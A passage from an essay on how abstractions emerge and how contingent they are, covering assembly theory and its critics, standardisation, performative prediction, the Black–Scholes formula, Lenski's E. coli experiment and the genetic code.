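Animals' bodies then gave other animals new patterns to learn. A young bird that has eaten one wasp may avoid yellow and black stripes for a long time. Before stinging insects existed, those colours did not predict pain. Several unrelated stinging species have similar stripes, partly because birds that learn to avoid one species tend to avoid the others. Harmless hoverflies have evolved the same pattern, and the more hoverflies there are, the less reliably it predicts a sting.

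### Measuring the work of selection

Species, minerals and stripes have no common unit. Assembly theory, which the chemist Leroy Cronin, the physicist Sara Walker and their colleagues developed, is an attempt to provide one, based on how hard an object is to build and how many copies of it exist.

An object's assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from basic parts, if anything already built can be reused without rebuilding it. For example, the string ABABABAB takes three steps: join A to B, join two copies of AB, and join two copies of ABAB. ABCDEFGH takes seven because it has no repeats. For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds.

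High indices alone prove little, because a random process can make one complicated object. Making the same one many times by chance is much harder, since each extra step multiplies the number of other things the process could have made. Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity*, combine the two quantities in a single formula:

*A = Σ e^(aᵢ) × (nᵢ − 1) / N*.

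Here *aᵢ* is the assembly index of the *i*th kind of object, *nᵢ* is the number of copies, and *N* is the total number of objects. A kind with only one copy adds nothing. An extra copy of an object with an index of 15 adds as much as about 22,000 extra copies of an object with an index of 5.

Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, tested whether the index could detect life. A mass spectrometer can break a molecule into fragments and sort them by mass, and molecules with few repeated parts tend to give more distinct fragments. For more than 100 known molecules, the number of peaks in the results correlated with the calculated index at 0.89, so the team could estimate the index of unknown molecules in a mixture.

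They then examined bacteria, yeast, seawater, beer, whisky, coal, rocks and laboratory mixtures that imitate the chemistry of the early Earth. They tested some samples blind, including a piece of the Murchison meteorite. Only samples that living things had produced contained molecules with an index above about 15. The instrument needed more than roughly 10,000 identical copies to detect a molecule. In a simple model of random assembly, a molecule with an index between 15 and 20 would form about once in 10²³ tries.

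Some products of life, including a sediment from a bay and some of the whiskies, fell below the threshold. Marshall and colleagues accept these misses because organisms make many simple molecules. Oxygen, for example, has the lowest possible index because its molecule has only two atoms, yet few molecules have done more to change which summaries describe the Earth well. The index measures how specific a pattern is, and the formula adds how often it recurs, but neither measures how much the pattern helps to predict anything else.

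### The dispute over the threshold

Hazen and colleagues looked for molecules above the threshold that form without life. They calculated indices for clusters of atoms that are thought to form in water or molten rock before becoming part of a mineral. The method behind the 2021 threshold gave 20 for a cluster in the rare mineral ewingite and 21 for one in ilmajokite. A stricter method gave 18 for both, but it would probably also lower the threshold to 13 or 14.

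Four of the clusters Hazen and colleagues examined scored above 15 by the first method. Three come from minerals that form by oxidation near the surface, which on Earth may depend on oxygen from photosynthesis. They describe the fourth, ilmajokite, as forming without influence from life, but in a later exchange they accepted that their earlier work had called it biologically mediated. They maintain that microbes played no part in assembling any of these clusters and that a lifeless planet with similar chemistry could produce them too.

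In *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life* (2024), Walker, Mathis and colleagues reply that the threshold of 15 applies only to organic molecules with covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. Nobody has measured the indices of the mineral clusters, and it may be impossible to count identical copies because the clusters readily combine with other ions in water. They argue that other materials should have different thresholds.

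Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to 'Experimental measurement of assembly indices'*, answer that the bonds in their clusters are also largely covalent, and that crystals up to a millimetre across imply at least a billion copies. They agree that minerals might have a different threshold and see signs of a limit below 25, which some biological molecules greatly exceed.

The defence saves the theory, but if every class of material has its own threshold, which researchers can find only by testing samples of known origin, the theory gives little guidance about unfamiliar chemistry on another planet. *The Physics of Causation* (2026) instead tries to calculate the threshold from the amount of material, as the highest index at which we should expect even one molecule without selection. It starts from a limit of about 13 for the lifeless samples in the 2021 data. The limit rises to about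 20 for a mole of material and about 44 for as many molecules as there are atoms in the Earth, so the threshold is not fixed at 15.

### Whether older measures do as well

Other critics object that the assembly index is a form of data compression, since both rely on reusing repeated pieces. In *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory* (2024), Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues applied standard compression methods to the 2021 data. One of the simplest, run-length encoding, replaces a run of identical symbols with one symbol and a count. Its results had a correlation of 0.9 with the assembly index across 18 extracts. Several of the older measures separated living from non-living samples at least as well as the index did. Ozelim, Uthamacumaran and colleagues make the stronger claim, in *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon entropy and Rendered Redundant* (2024), that Shannon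 entropy makes the theory unnecessary.

Kempes and colleagues show that the index is not equivalent to Shannon entropy or to the common compression methods. The simplest kind of entropy depends only on how often each letter occurs, so ABABABAB and AAAABBBB have the same entropy, but the first takes three joining steps and the second takes five. They also prove that finding the exact index of a string is an NP-complete problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method, whereas the common compression methods are fast. *Assembly Spaces* (2026) offers fast methods that approximate the index.

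Kempes and colleagues reject description length as a substitute too. A short program can print the first 100 digits of the number *e*, so a chain molecule that spelled out those digits would have a short description. But chemistry without life has no computer to run the program, and the molecule would be about as hard to assemble as one with 100 random digits. This is a good reason to prefer the index when estimating what chemistry could produce by chance.

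*Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index* (2026) has since clarified the mathematical side of the dispute. It proves that the index of a string equals the size of the smallest set of rules of a certain kind that generates it, and finding such a set is a well-known problem in data compression. The critics were therefore right that the index is related to compression, though it does differ, as the theory's proponents said, from the particular methods they were accused of reinventing.

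Neither result settles whether the index detects life better than measures that are easier to compute. In *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that the index beats two older scores of chemical complexity. On one of these scores, benzo[j]fluoranthene, a molecule found in meteorites, has a value typical of molecules with an assembly index of 15, but its assembly index is 6. When they tried to translate assembly thresholds into thresholds on the older scores, 17% to 32% of the molecules that should have been below the new threshold were above it. But this test assumes that the assembly threshold is correct, and it doesn't include the compression methods that the critics used. A fairer test would apply all the measures to a large set of blinded samples.

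Space missions may not provide one soon. According to *Elemental Stoichiometry as an Ecological Biosignature with Applications to Life Detection* (2026), nearly all the molecules that planetary missions could detect fall below the threshold.

Rutter and colleagues also compared natural products with PubChem, a general database of about 100 million compounds. PubChem molecules had higher indices on average than natural products of the same size. Some of the highest indices belonged to drugs that exist only because chemists made them.

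## What human civilisation added

People can write a concept down, teach it to strangers and then change part of the world to fit it. A chemist, for example, can draw a molecule before any copy of it exists, whereas natural selection can only favour or discard variants that mutation has already produced. Some of the abstractions people create this way depend on what people make, and others on what they believe.

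### Making things to a type

Until the nineteenth century, most workshops cut screw threads to their own patterns, so a nut often fitted only the bolt that came with it. In 1841, the English engineer Joseph Whitworth proposed that every workshop cut threads at the same angle, with a fixed number of threads per inch for each diameter. Most countries now use a metric standard. An M6 bolt is 6 millimetres across, and one full turn normally moves it forward by 1 millimetre. An M6 nut from a factory in Brazil will fit an M6 bolt from a factory in Japan, even if neither factory has ever handled the other's products.

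A written standard also prevents the build-up of errors that ruined the long chains of copies in the switch example. Factories check their screws against the standard rather than against last year's screws, so small mistakes don't pass from one batch to the next.

A standard type can change the things around it too. Most shipping containers are 8 feet wide and either 20 or 40 feet long, with fittings in the same places at the corners so that cranes can grip them. Since the 1960s, companies have built ships, lorries, railway wagons and ports to match. The size of a container in one port therefore helps predict the size of a lorry trailer on another continent. Because the walls enclose the cargo, a crane driver who knows a container's size and weight can move it in almost the same way whether it holds shoes or tyres.

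Grain merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago created a new abstraction by removing the barriers between different farmers' grain. As the historian William Cronon describes in *Nature's Metropolis* (1991), farmers used to ship grain in sacks, and each sack stayed separate until it reached its final buyer. Warehouses then began to pour grain from many farms into the same bins, so nobody could tell who had grown a particular bushel. Inspectors graded the grain, and the owner of a receipt could collect the same amount of the same grade. "Chicago No. 2 white winter wheat" became a good summary partly because mixing had erased much of the information the label left out, much as collisions in a gas erase information about where the molecules were. Traders could buy 5,000 bushels of this wheat before anyone had harvested it.

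According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, philosophers usually define an artefact as an object that someone makes intentionally, by modifying materials, for some purpose. It is harder to say what makes an artefact the kind of thing it is. Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, argues that an object is a chair only if its maker had a definite idea of what chairs are, largely shared that idea with some earlier makers (if there were any), and largely succeeded in carrying it out. She points out that what an object can do isn't enough to determine its kind, since a broken screwdriver is still a screwdriver, and a wok-shaped metal snow sledge is not a wok, even if you could cook in it.

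On this account, the maker's idea explains why the chairs are alike, just as the pattern in the copier's memory does. The idea can also change over time. Thomasson's example is a style of men's loose breeches from the 1850s, which gradually developed into sportswear and, separately, women's underwear, both called "knickers".

Many new abstractions are not artefacts in the philosophers' sense, because nobody made them deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia article compares a path that someone made on purpose with an identical one that people wore by walking the same way every day. Both paths are equally good for predicting where people will walk tomorrow. The article also notes that archaeologists learn as much from discarded chips of flint as from the intended tools.

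### Forests planted to match a table

People can also rebuild something to fit their summary of it. James Scott, an American political scientist, describes a case in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber, and therefore revenue, their forests would yield each year.

The forester Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had his assistants walk through a wood side by side with boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They hammered a nail of the right colour into every tree they passed. Beckmann could then subtract the leftover nails of each colour from the number they had started with to find how many trees of each size the wood contained. Foresters then drew up tables for a standard tree, which gave the volume of timber to expect at each size and age.

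These tables were most useful where the trees were alike, and foresters began to make them alike. They cleared away undergrowth and replanted whole areas with one species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows of trees of the same age. A forester had needed many assistants to estimate the timber in the old mixed woods, but could predict most of it in the new ones from the year of planting and the quality of the soil.

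The first generation of spruce grew very well, partly because it was living off soil that the old forest had built up. The problems took about a century to become obvious. Scott quotes an estimate that growth fell by 20% to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce. Storms blew the trees down more easily because they were all the same age and height, and pests that fed on spruce had a continuous supply of food. Foresters eventually put up nesting boxes and brought in colonies of ants to replace some of what their predecessors had removed.

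The tables left out dead wood, insects, birds and most of what lived in the soil. Leaving them out did little harm to predictions while the old forest kept them roughly constant. Once foresters used the tables to manage the forest, these things began to change, and timber yields changed with them. The failure was only partial, since the plantations produced a great deal of timber and spruce is still one of the most common trees in German forests. But it shows that an accurate summary can become inaccurate when people use it to decide what to remove.

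A strawberry market in central France fared better. Garcia (1986), in *Social Construction of Perfect Market*, describes how growers at Fontaines-en-Sologne, with an economic adviser's help, set up an auction to match the textbook model of perfect competition. The building kept buyers and sellers apart so they couldn't wink or nod to each other, and everyone saw the same prices on an electronic board. Growers had to settle quality and quantity before the bidding began, so only the price was left to decide.

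When Garcia returned years later, the auction was selling almost five times as many strawberries as at the start, about 2,000 tonnes in 2002. By then supermarket chains had become major customers, and they wanted prices fixed a week in advance. The shippers who supplied them had to sell at these fixed prices while buying at prices that changed daily. The textbook model still described the auction room well, but it had never covered sales to supermarkets.

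### The weight of what people have made

In *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (2020), Emily Elhacham and colleagues estimated the total mass of what people have built. They used records of the concrete, gravel, brick, asphalt, metal and other materials people had put into use since 1900, and left out what had since been demolished or thrown away. For living things, they combined an existing global estimate with satellite data and models of vegetation. Both totals came to about 1.1 trillion tonnes in 2020. Human-made mass was about 3% of living biomass in 1900, but it had recently been doubling roughly every 20 years.

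Elhacham and colleagues give an uncertainty of six years either way for the date when human-made mass overtakes living mass. The date also depends on definitions. They counted living things by dry weight. Including the water would move the date to about 2037. Keeping dry weight but counting rubbish and rubble as human-made would move it to about 2013.

Concrete and asphalt make up much of the human-made total. Ribbonfarm adds that most metals would not exist in nearly pure form in air that contains oxygen unless living things kept producing them. A kilometre of motorway outweighs a large share of the world's banknotes, so total mass, like the count of minerals, is a poor guide to how many new abstractions there are or how much they help with prediction.

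### Things that work because people accept them

A screwdriver turns screws because of its shape and hardness, whereas a banknote buys bread only because the baker expects other people to accept it in turn. The philosopher John Searle calls the banknote's role a status function, meaning a function that something can perform only because people collectively accept it as having that function. In his account, people create status functions by accepting rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, notes from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing count as money in the United States.

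Borders work similarly. For much of its length, the border between the United States and Canada follows a line of latitude that no river or mountain range marks. If you know which side of the line a town is on, you can predict its currency, the units on its speed-limit signs and which country's laws its police enforce. You can also infer the side from any one of these facts. The country is therefore approximately a natural latent over many facts about the town. The border has also changed the landscape, because workers keep a strip about 6 metres wide clear of trees where it passes through forest.

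Thomasson points out that Searle's formula needs some adjustment for laws. People who accept a piece of paper as money give a new role to an existing object, but a parliament that passes a law by a show of hands creates something that is neither the hands nor the paper on which a clerk records the vote. She also points out that people can keep an institution going while misunderstanding it. A society might believe that God chose its king, when he is king only because its members all accept him.

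However, a society can't make one kind of mistake about its own institutions. If it accepts that cowry shells count as money, it can't later discover that the shells were never money there. By contrast, everyone on Earth could be wrong about what makes something gold. A society can also be wrong about other social facts; as Thomasson notes, a group of people can be bigoted without believing that they are.

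People, unlike trees, can also react to the way others classify them. A patient who hears a diagnosis may begin to think and act differently. The philosopher Ian Hacking calls this the looping effect, and his best-known example is multiple personality. Psychiatrists rarely diagnosed it before the 1970s, and the early patients typically had two or three personalities. As the diagnosis became widely known, more people showed the symptoms, and within about a decade the average patient had 17 personalities. The description based on the first few cases soon stopped fitting, partly because it had spread, and psychiatrists revised it to fit the new patients. This doesn't imply that the patients were pretending.

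### Predictions that change what they predict

In one sense, social institutions obviously depend on what people think. Healy (2006), in *mackenzies engine*, remarks that an options exchange, unlike Halley's Comet, can't carry on without people's actions, but finds this kind of dependence not very interesting. It is more informative to ask whether acting on a belief makes it more or less accurate.

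Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give this question a mathematical form. A model with parameters *θ* makes predictions, people act on them, and the world then produces data. The distribution map *D* gives the distribution of data, *D(θ)*, that results from using the model *θ*. Let *ℓ(Z; θ)* be the model's loss, a measure of its error on a piece of data *Z*. A model *θₛ* is stable if

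*θₛ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z follows D(θₛ)*.

If people use the model, the model that best fits the resulting data is that same model.

An obvious way to look for a stable model is to keep refitting: use a model, collect the data that result, fit a new model to them, and repeat. Whether this works depends on three quantities:

- *ε* is the sensitivity of the world. If the parameters change by some amount, the distribution of data moves by at most *ε* times that amount.
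- *γ* is the least curvature of the loss. When it is large, the error rises steeply as the parameters move away from the best fit.
- *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that one round of refitting multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most *εβ/γ*. If *ε < γ/β*, this factor is below 1, so repeated refitting converges to a single stable model from any starting point. The 2023 survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* explains that, intuitively, the improvement from each refit has to outweigh the data shift it causes.

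Suppose a newspaper predicts how many people will attend a village fair. A thousand people would go whatever it printed, and others go only because they expect a crowd. The newspaper's first prediction is zero, and each year after that it prints the previous year's attendance. If it measures its error by the squared difference between prediction and attendance, *β* equals *γ*, so refitting converges when *ε* is less than 1.

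| Year | Prediction if each predicted visitor attracts 0.5 more | Prediction if each predicted visitor attracts 1.5 more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 1,750 | 4,750 |
| 5 | 1,875 | 8,125 |

In the first case, the predictions approach 2,000, which is stable because a prediction of 2,000 attracts 1,000 visitors on top of the original 1,000. In the second case, they keep growing until the model stops applying, presumably because the village runs out of space.

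A stable prediction doesn't always have the smallest error. Suppose a bank offers better terms to borrowers it trusts, so that their chance of repaying a loan is 60% plus one-fifth of the chance the bank predicts. A prediction of 75% is stable, because the true chance is then also 75%. If the bank instead predicts 83%, the true chance rises to about 77%. The prediction is now too high, but its average squared error falls slightly, from about 0.188 to 0.183, because the borrowers have become easier to predict. A predictor can therefore reduce its error by making outcomes more predictable, even if its predictions become somewhat biased.

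Sometimes no prediction is stable. In a simple version of the traffic app, drivers take a shortcut whenever the app puts the chance of a jam there at 50% or less, and the shortcut then always jams. If the app gives a higher figure, they stay away and the road is clear. An app that refits every day will keep switching between predictions of 0% and 100%. Similar jumps can occur wherever people act on a cutoff, such as when a school offers extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below some level.

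*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that a random mixture of models can be stable even then. The result concerns methods that learn as data arrive. A method's regret is how much worse its predictions did in total than the best single model would have done on the same data. If the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, then picking at random among the models the method has used so far comes ever closer to being stable. This holds however people respond to predictions, and however strongly. It also avoids the need to compute a single stable model, which can be extremely hard even when one exists.

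For the shortcut, the app could predict a 50% chance of a jam on a random half of days and 51% on the others. The road would jam on half of all days, and always predicting 50% would do only slightly better on the same data, with an average squared error of 0.250 instead of 0.255. Wentworth similarly suggests that the app randomise its advice. But stability is a modest achievement here, since the road would be clear on exactly the days when the app predicted the higher chance of a jam.

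Money seems to have at least two stable predictions. Shops have a reason to accept a new kind of token if everyone expects them to accept it, and a reason to refuse it if everyone expects them to refuse. The condition for convergence to a single stable model must therefore fail for money, and which outcome a society reaches depends on where it starts.

### Option prices and the Black–Scholes formula

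The best-studied case of a theory that changed what it described comes from finance. A call option is the right to buy a share at a set price on or before a set date. In 1973, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what such an option should cost. The formula needs the current share price, the set price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility, a measure of how much its price fluctuates. Traders can look up all of these except the volatility, which they must estimate.

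The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in the same year. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) reports that deviations of 30% to 40% from the formula's prices were common in the early months, but that by 1976 to 1978 they were typically about 2%. By 1986, the typical deviation for options on stock indexes was below 1%, according to *Derivatives, marijuana and thalidomide*, an Athenarium essay that draws on the paper.

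Much of this change came from people who used the formula to trade. MacKenzie's chapter *Is Economics Performative?* (2007) describes how Black sold sheets of computer-generated prices, at $300 a month for 100 stocks in 1975, which traders carried around the trading floor. If one option on a share looked expensive compared with another, they sold it and bought the other, which pushed both prices towards the formula's values. In 1976, the economist Mark Rubinstein found that the market prices on the screen at a new exchange in San Francisco were identical to those on the sheet, though such a close match was unusual.

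The market also came to resemble the formula's assumptions. Black and Scholes had assumed that trading costs nothing and that investors can borrow the full price of a share at the lowest interest rate. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and Its Worlds*, calls these assumptions wildly unrealistic for 1973, but they became much less so, partly because computers made trading cheaper. American rules also prevented investors from buying shares entirely with borrowed money, but regulators exempted options dealers who were buying shares to offset their risks, provided that they held close to the number of shares the formula recommended.

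The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the volatility that would justify an option's price. Black and Scholes's theory implies that all options on the same share with the same end date should give the same volatility. When they do, and the other inputs are known, volatility is a natural latent over the options' prices, so any one price is enough to work it out. Trading firms began to rely on this. Without listing prices, a trader could tell head office that he could "buy Arco on a 15", meaning that options on that oil company's shares implied a volatility of 15% a year.

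On 19 October 1987, share prices in the United States fell by more than a fifth. The formula assumes that prices move in many small steps. Jens Jackwerth and Rubinstein later calculated that the day's fall in one stock-index contract had a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁶⁰ under that assumption. Since the crash, options that protect investors against a large fall have cost more than the formula predicts, so options on the same index with different set prices imply different volatilities. Traders still quote implied volatilities, but they now need a curve of them instead of a single number.

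Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, takes the crash as proof that the formula was never self-fulfilling. He is right about share prices, because traders who used the formula could change option prices but couldn't make the stock market move only in small steps. But the crash doesn't show that the earlier fit between the formula and option prices was an accident. MacKenzie later suggested that the theory may even have made the crash worse, because some funds used it to design strategies that sold shares automatically as prices fell.

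Other researchers have found broad features of the formula in option prices from long before 1973, which is a more difficult problem for MacKenzie and Millo. Some of the fit must have been there already, and cheaper trading would probably have improved it even if nobody had owned one of Black's sheets. The strongest evidence that the formula itself mattered is that traders used it to choose which options to buy and sell, since this would directly reduce the deviations. It isn't possible to say how much of the fall from 30% or 40% to 2% those trades account for.

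### Whether kinds that depend on minds are natural

Many philosophers would deny that money or borders could be natural in any sense. Thomasson sets out, and then qualifies, a common view that a natural kind exists whether or not anyone thinks about it, and that everyone could be ignorant of it or mistaken about it. Gold meets both conditions, while money meets neither. Some philosophers go further and deny that even chairs and biscuits exist. In their view, a baker only rearranges existing particles, and we pick out biscuits because of our needs and interests.

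In the natural abstraction hypothesis, "natural" instead means that many learners would arrive at the same summary because of how the world is. A regularity that depends on people's brains can still be natural in this sense, because brains are part of the world too, and what people believe affects where they walk, what they build and what they hand over in shops.

Suppose a visitor who has never heard of money watches a street market for a month. She sees people give up food and tools for printed paper. She notices that, at every stall, the number on the paper predicts how much they will give up. She could learn all this without asking anyone what they believe, though a definition of money in terms of atoms might be very long.

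Physical properties alone don't explain why people value banknotes. One evening in November 2016, the Indian government announced that the existing 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, about 86% of the country's cash by value, would stop being legal tender at midnight. The notes were physically the same the next morning, but many shops no longer accepted them.

Thomasson reaches a similar conclusion from philosophy. A society has a special authority over its own institutions because what its members accept helps make those institutions what they are. Outsiders lack this authority, so they have to investigate what counts as money in another society and can get it completely wrong, just as anyone can be wrong about gold.

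This reply works only to the extent that an institution affects what people do. The visitor would discover that money exists within days, and that borders exist soon after she began to travel. She would probably never notice an old law that nobody obeys or enforces, unless she learned to read and came across it in a book.

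## Which new abstractions could have been otherwise

The visitor could learn what money is by watching one market, but no amount of watching would show her whether the town was bound to have it. For that, she would need to know how often money appears in towns that start out the same way.

We can therefore use probability to measure how contingent an abstraction is. Let *S* be a description of the world before the subsystem acted, *L* the laws of physics, and *A* the statement that a particular abstraction later fits. The further *P(A | S, L)* is below 1, the more contingent the abstraction. In bits, this is −log₂ *P(A | S, L)*, so an abstraction that had a 1 in 1,024 chance is contingent by 10 bits.

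*S* has to be a summary, because if it gave the exact state of every particle and the laws were deterministic, every probability would be 0 or 1, and nothing that happened could have been otherwise. The probabilities also depend on the date of the summary. Coins in the name of Henry VIII were unlikely in 1500, but very likely once his brother Arthur had died in 1502.

In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) find that biologists use "contingency" in two ways. Some mean that identical starting points can lead to different outcomes, and others mean that an outcome depends on an earlier event that need not have happened. The outcome's probability over time covers both meanings, since it starts below 1 and jumps when an event such as Arthur's death occurs.

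### Form and filling

Many disputes about contingency mix up a general form, such as "some medium of exchange", with the particular thing that fills it, such as the rupee. The filling can't exist without the form, so

*P(filling) = P(form) × P(filling | form)*,

and the bits add up. In the copying example, once the copier was ready to write one of its patterns at every site, it was almost certain that the sites would come to share some pattern. The form was contingent by about 0 bits and the particular pattern by 10.

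The handedness of life may be a similar case. Most amino acids have two mirror-image versions, and organisms build their proteins almost entirely from the left-handed one. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* (Solé, Kempes and colleagues, 2024) describes explanations in which some process amplifies a small imbalance until one version takes over. If the two versions were initially equally likely to take over, the outcome has only 1 bit of contingency.

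The line between form and filling can be drawn at different levels, and no single level is the correct one. "Coins" is one filling of "medium of exchange", "silver pennies" is one filling of "coins", and "silver pennies of Henry VIII" is one filling of "silver pennies". Two people who agree on all the probabilities can still disagree about whether money is contingent if they have different levels in mind.

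### Concepts that recur

Ruthenis (2025) draws a related distinction in *Abstract Mathematical Concepts vs. Abstractions Over Real-World Systems*. Concepts such as "vector", "agent" and "market" would be useful even in universes very different from ours, while "tree" and "my friend Alice" seem to belong to the part of the world where those things exist.

It is surprisingly hard to say what separates the two groups. It isn't enough that mathematicians can define a vector by a list of axioms without mentioning our world, because physicists can nearly do the same for the laws that eventually produced trees. Nor is it enough that people could cut down every tree but can't change what a vector is, because blowing up the Earth would also leave "market" with much less to describe.

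Ruthenis prefers to test whether a concept recurs. "Market" helps describe a single shop, a national economy and some biological systems, and "agent" applies to animals, people, companies and governments. "Earthly tree" has only one place in the scheme of useful concepts. Trees in paintings and novels don't count as further places because someone copied the concept there, whereas vectors describe both gravity and the flow of water without anyone having copied them.

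One commenter suggested "animal" as a concept more general than "human" but less general than "agent". Ruthenis replied that animals are as tied to the Earth as trees are, while "system produced by selection" is a general concept. He accepted that you could get from that general concept to "animal" by adding details of the Earth's history one at a time. He guessed that each concept along the way would recur in many places, occur in exactly one, or fit nothing.

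Trees seem to count against this guess. Small plants have evolved into tall woody ones many times, in only distantly related lineages, probably because tall plants get more light. So "tree" recurs among the Earth's plants, though not at other levels of organisation as "agent" does. A less detailed concept, such as "competitor that grows over its rivals", might apply on other planets too, but then whether the abstraction could have been otherwise depends on how much detail you leave out.

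Another commenter thought that recurrence was the same as simplicity. Ruthenis expects the two to go together in practice, but points out that mathematicians can build a concept as complicated as "tree" through a series of simple definitions.

Distinguishing a concept from its instances matters for contingency because a general concept may have nothing to describe for billions of years. The concept of a market would be coherent in a universe of gas and rock, but that doesn't make a market likely to ever form there. If a form keeps appearing without being copied, that is evidence that it arises easily.

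### Replaying evolution

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to the distant past, such as the time of the animals preserved in the Burgess Shale, and letting it run again. He doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve a second time. Simon Conway Morris, who studied the same fossils, argues that the problems organisms face have only a few good solutions, so evolution keeps finding them. According to *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, he compared evolution to a drop of water that runs downhill and always ends up in the ocean. Part of their disagreement is about how broadly to describe the outcome, since a rerun could produce swimmers, fliers and predators again without any familiar species.

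Gould thought nobody could perform his experiment, but biologists have since done it on a small scale. In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestor and kept them in identical conditions, with a limited supply of glucose. All twelve evolved larger cells and faster growth. Mutations often affected the same genes in different populations, but rarely the same letter of DNA. Only half the populations evolved much higher mutation rates.

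The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reports that one population evolved the ability to use it after about 31,500 generations, and its numbers then grew several-fold. The amount of citrate had barely helped predict how many bacteria a flask would support, but in this population it became one of the best predictors. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* reports that none of the other eleven populations could use citrate even after 70,000 generations.

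Lenski's team restarted the unusual population thousands of times, using frozen samples from 16 points in its history. Citrate use evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, so at least one earlier mutation must have made it more likely. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, helped to explain the delay. The ability would have been slightly useful to the original ancestor, but mutations that improved growth on glucose were far more useful and outcompeted it. For a while, these mutations made citrate use harmful. Later mutations made it slightly useful again, when competition from other mutations had eased.

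One success in twelve gives only a rough estimate of the probability, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 38%. This estimate also applies only to Lenski's conditions, because other researchers have obtained more citrate-using *E. coli* through prolonged and intense selection.

Evolution in nature covers far more time than experiments do, but under less controlled conditions. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times in mammals, three of them within the order that includes cats and dogs. Blount and colleagues point out that such counts don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many other lineages faced the same conditions and never evolved sabre teeth. They also list things that evolved only once, including elephants, octopuses, chameleons and the human lineage. New Zealand is also hard to reconcile with Conway Morris's view. Its only native land mammals were bats, and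 instead of copies of the usual mammals it ended up with kiwis, moas, giant flightless insects and a bat that forages on the ground.

Sometimes the same way of feeding evolves more than once, using different body parts. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both eat grubs that live inside wood. A woodpecker hammers into the wood with its beak and extracts the grubs with its long tongue, while an aye-aye gnaws with its teeth and uses a long, thin finger. They differ because birds had no teeth or fingers to adapt for this and primates had no beak. Close relatives converge more often than distant ones, in the wild and apparently in the laboratory too, so a shared starting point explains part of the convergence that might seem to be due to the solution being good.

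### The genetic code

Every known organism uses nearly the same genetic code. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, and each of the 64 possible triplets, or codons, stands for one of 20 amino acids or for "stop". You can work out the code from a bacterium and use it to predict almost any protein in a tobacco plant from the plant's genes. *Optimization of the standard genetic code according to three codon positions* puts the number of possible codes at about 1.5 × 10⁸⁴. If all were equally likely, the contingency of ours, measured as the information needed to pick it out from the rest, would be about 280 bits.

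In *The Origin of the Genetic Code*, Crick (1968) sets out two extreme explanations of why all organisms share the same code. In the stereochemical theory, each amino acid physically fits its codons, so any life that used these molecules would have the same code. In the frozen accident theory, the codon assignments arose by chance in a common ancestor of all life. Once organisms had many complex proteins, any change to the code would have altered most of them at once, so the code stopped changing.

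Crick thought it unlikely that every amino acid physically fits its codons. He cited a mutant of *E. coli* in which one of the small molecules that match amino acids to codons had changed. The part that binds to the codon was different, but the molecule apparently still picked up the same amino acid. He left open that physical fit had mattered for some amino acids, or early on.

The code was less frozen than he expected. Biologists have found several natural variants of it and have engineered organisms in which some codons have new meanings. According to *The genetic code at the balance point of error and demand*, published in 2026, these engineered organisms survive but are at a measurable disadvantage. The paper also distinguishes why the code stopped changing from why it has these particular assignments. Freezing explains only the first, since it could have preserved almost any code that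 early life happened to use.

The assignments aren't random. If a cell misreads one letter of a codon, it often inserts the right amino acid anyway, or a chemically similar one. In 1998, Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst compared the code with a million random alternatives that kept its grouping of codons but shuffled the amino acids among the groups. By their measure, only one alternative limited the damage from errors better. Other measures give less extreme results. Novozhilov, Wolf and Koonin (2007), in *Evolution of the genetic code*, say only that several studies found the code more robust than a substantial majority of random codes, and describe it as a random code that evolution partly optimised.

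Even the one-in-a-million result leaves much of the genetic code to chance. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to assign 20 amino acids to 20 groups of codons, and picking one takes about 61 bits. If one in a million of these codes is at least as robust as ours, there are more than two trillion such codes, and picking one of them takes about 41 bits. A simulation in *Horizontal transfer of code fragments between protocells* supports this, because it produced a highly robust code that differs from the real one.

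The genetic code might have become robust to errors without being selected for robustness. Crick suggested that early life used only a few amino acids and added others later. If each new amino acid took over codons from a chemically similar one, similar amino acids would end up with similar codons. *Frozen Accident Pushing 50* (2017) treats physical fit, gradual expansion and chance as possible parts of the explanation. Unless physical fit explains most of the table, a shared code that limits errors was probably a likely outcome, but this particular table was very unlikely.

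### Farming, writing and money

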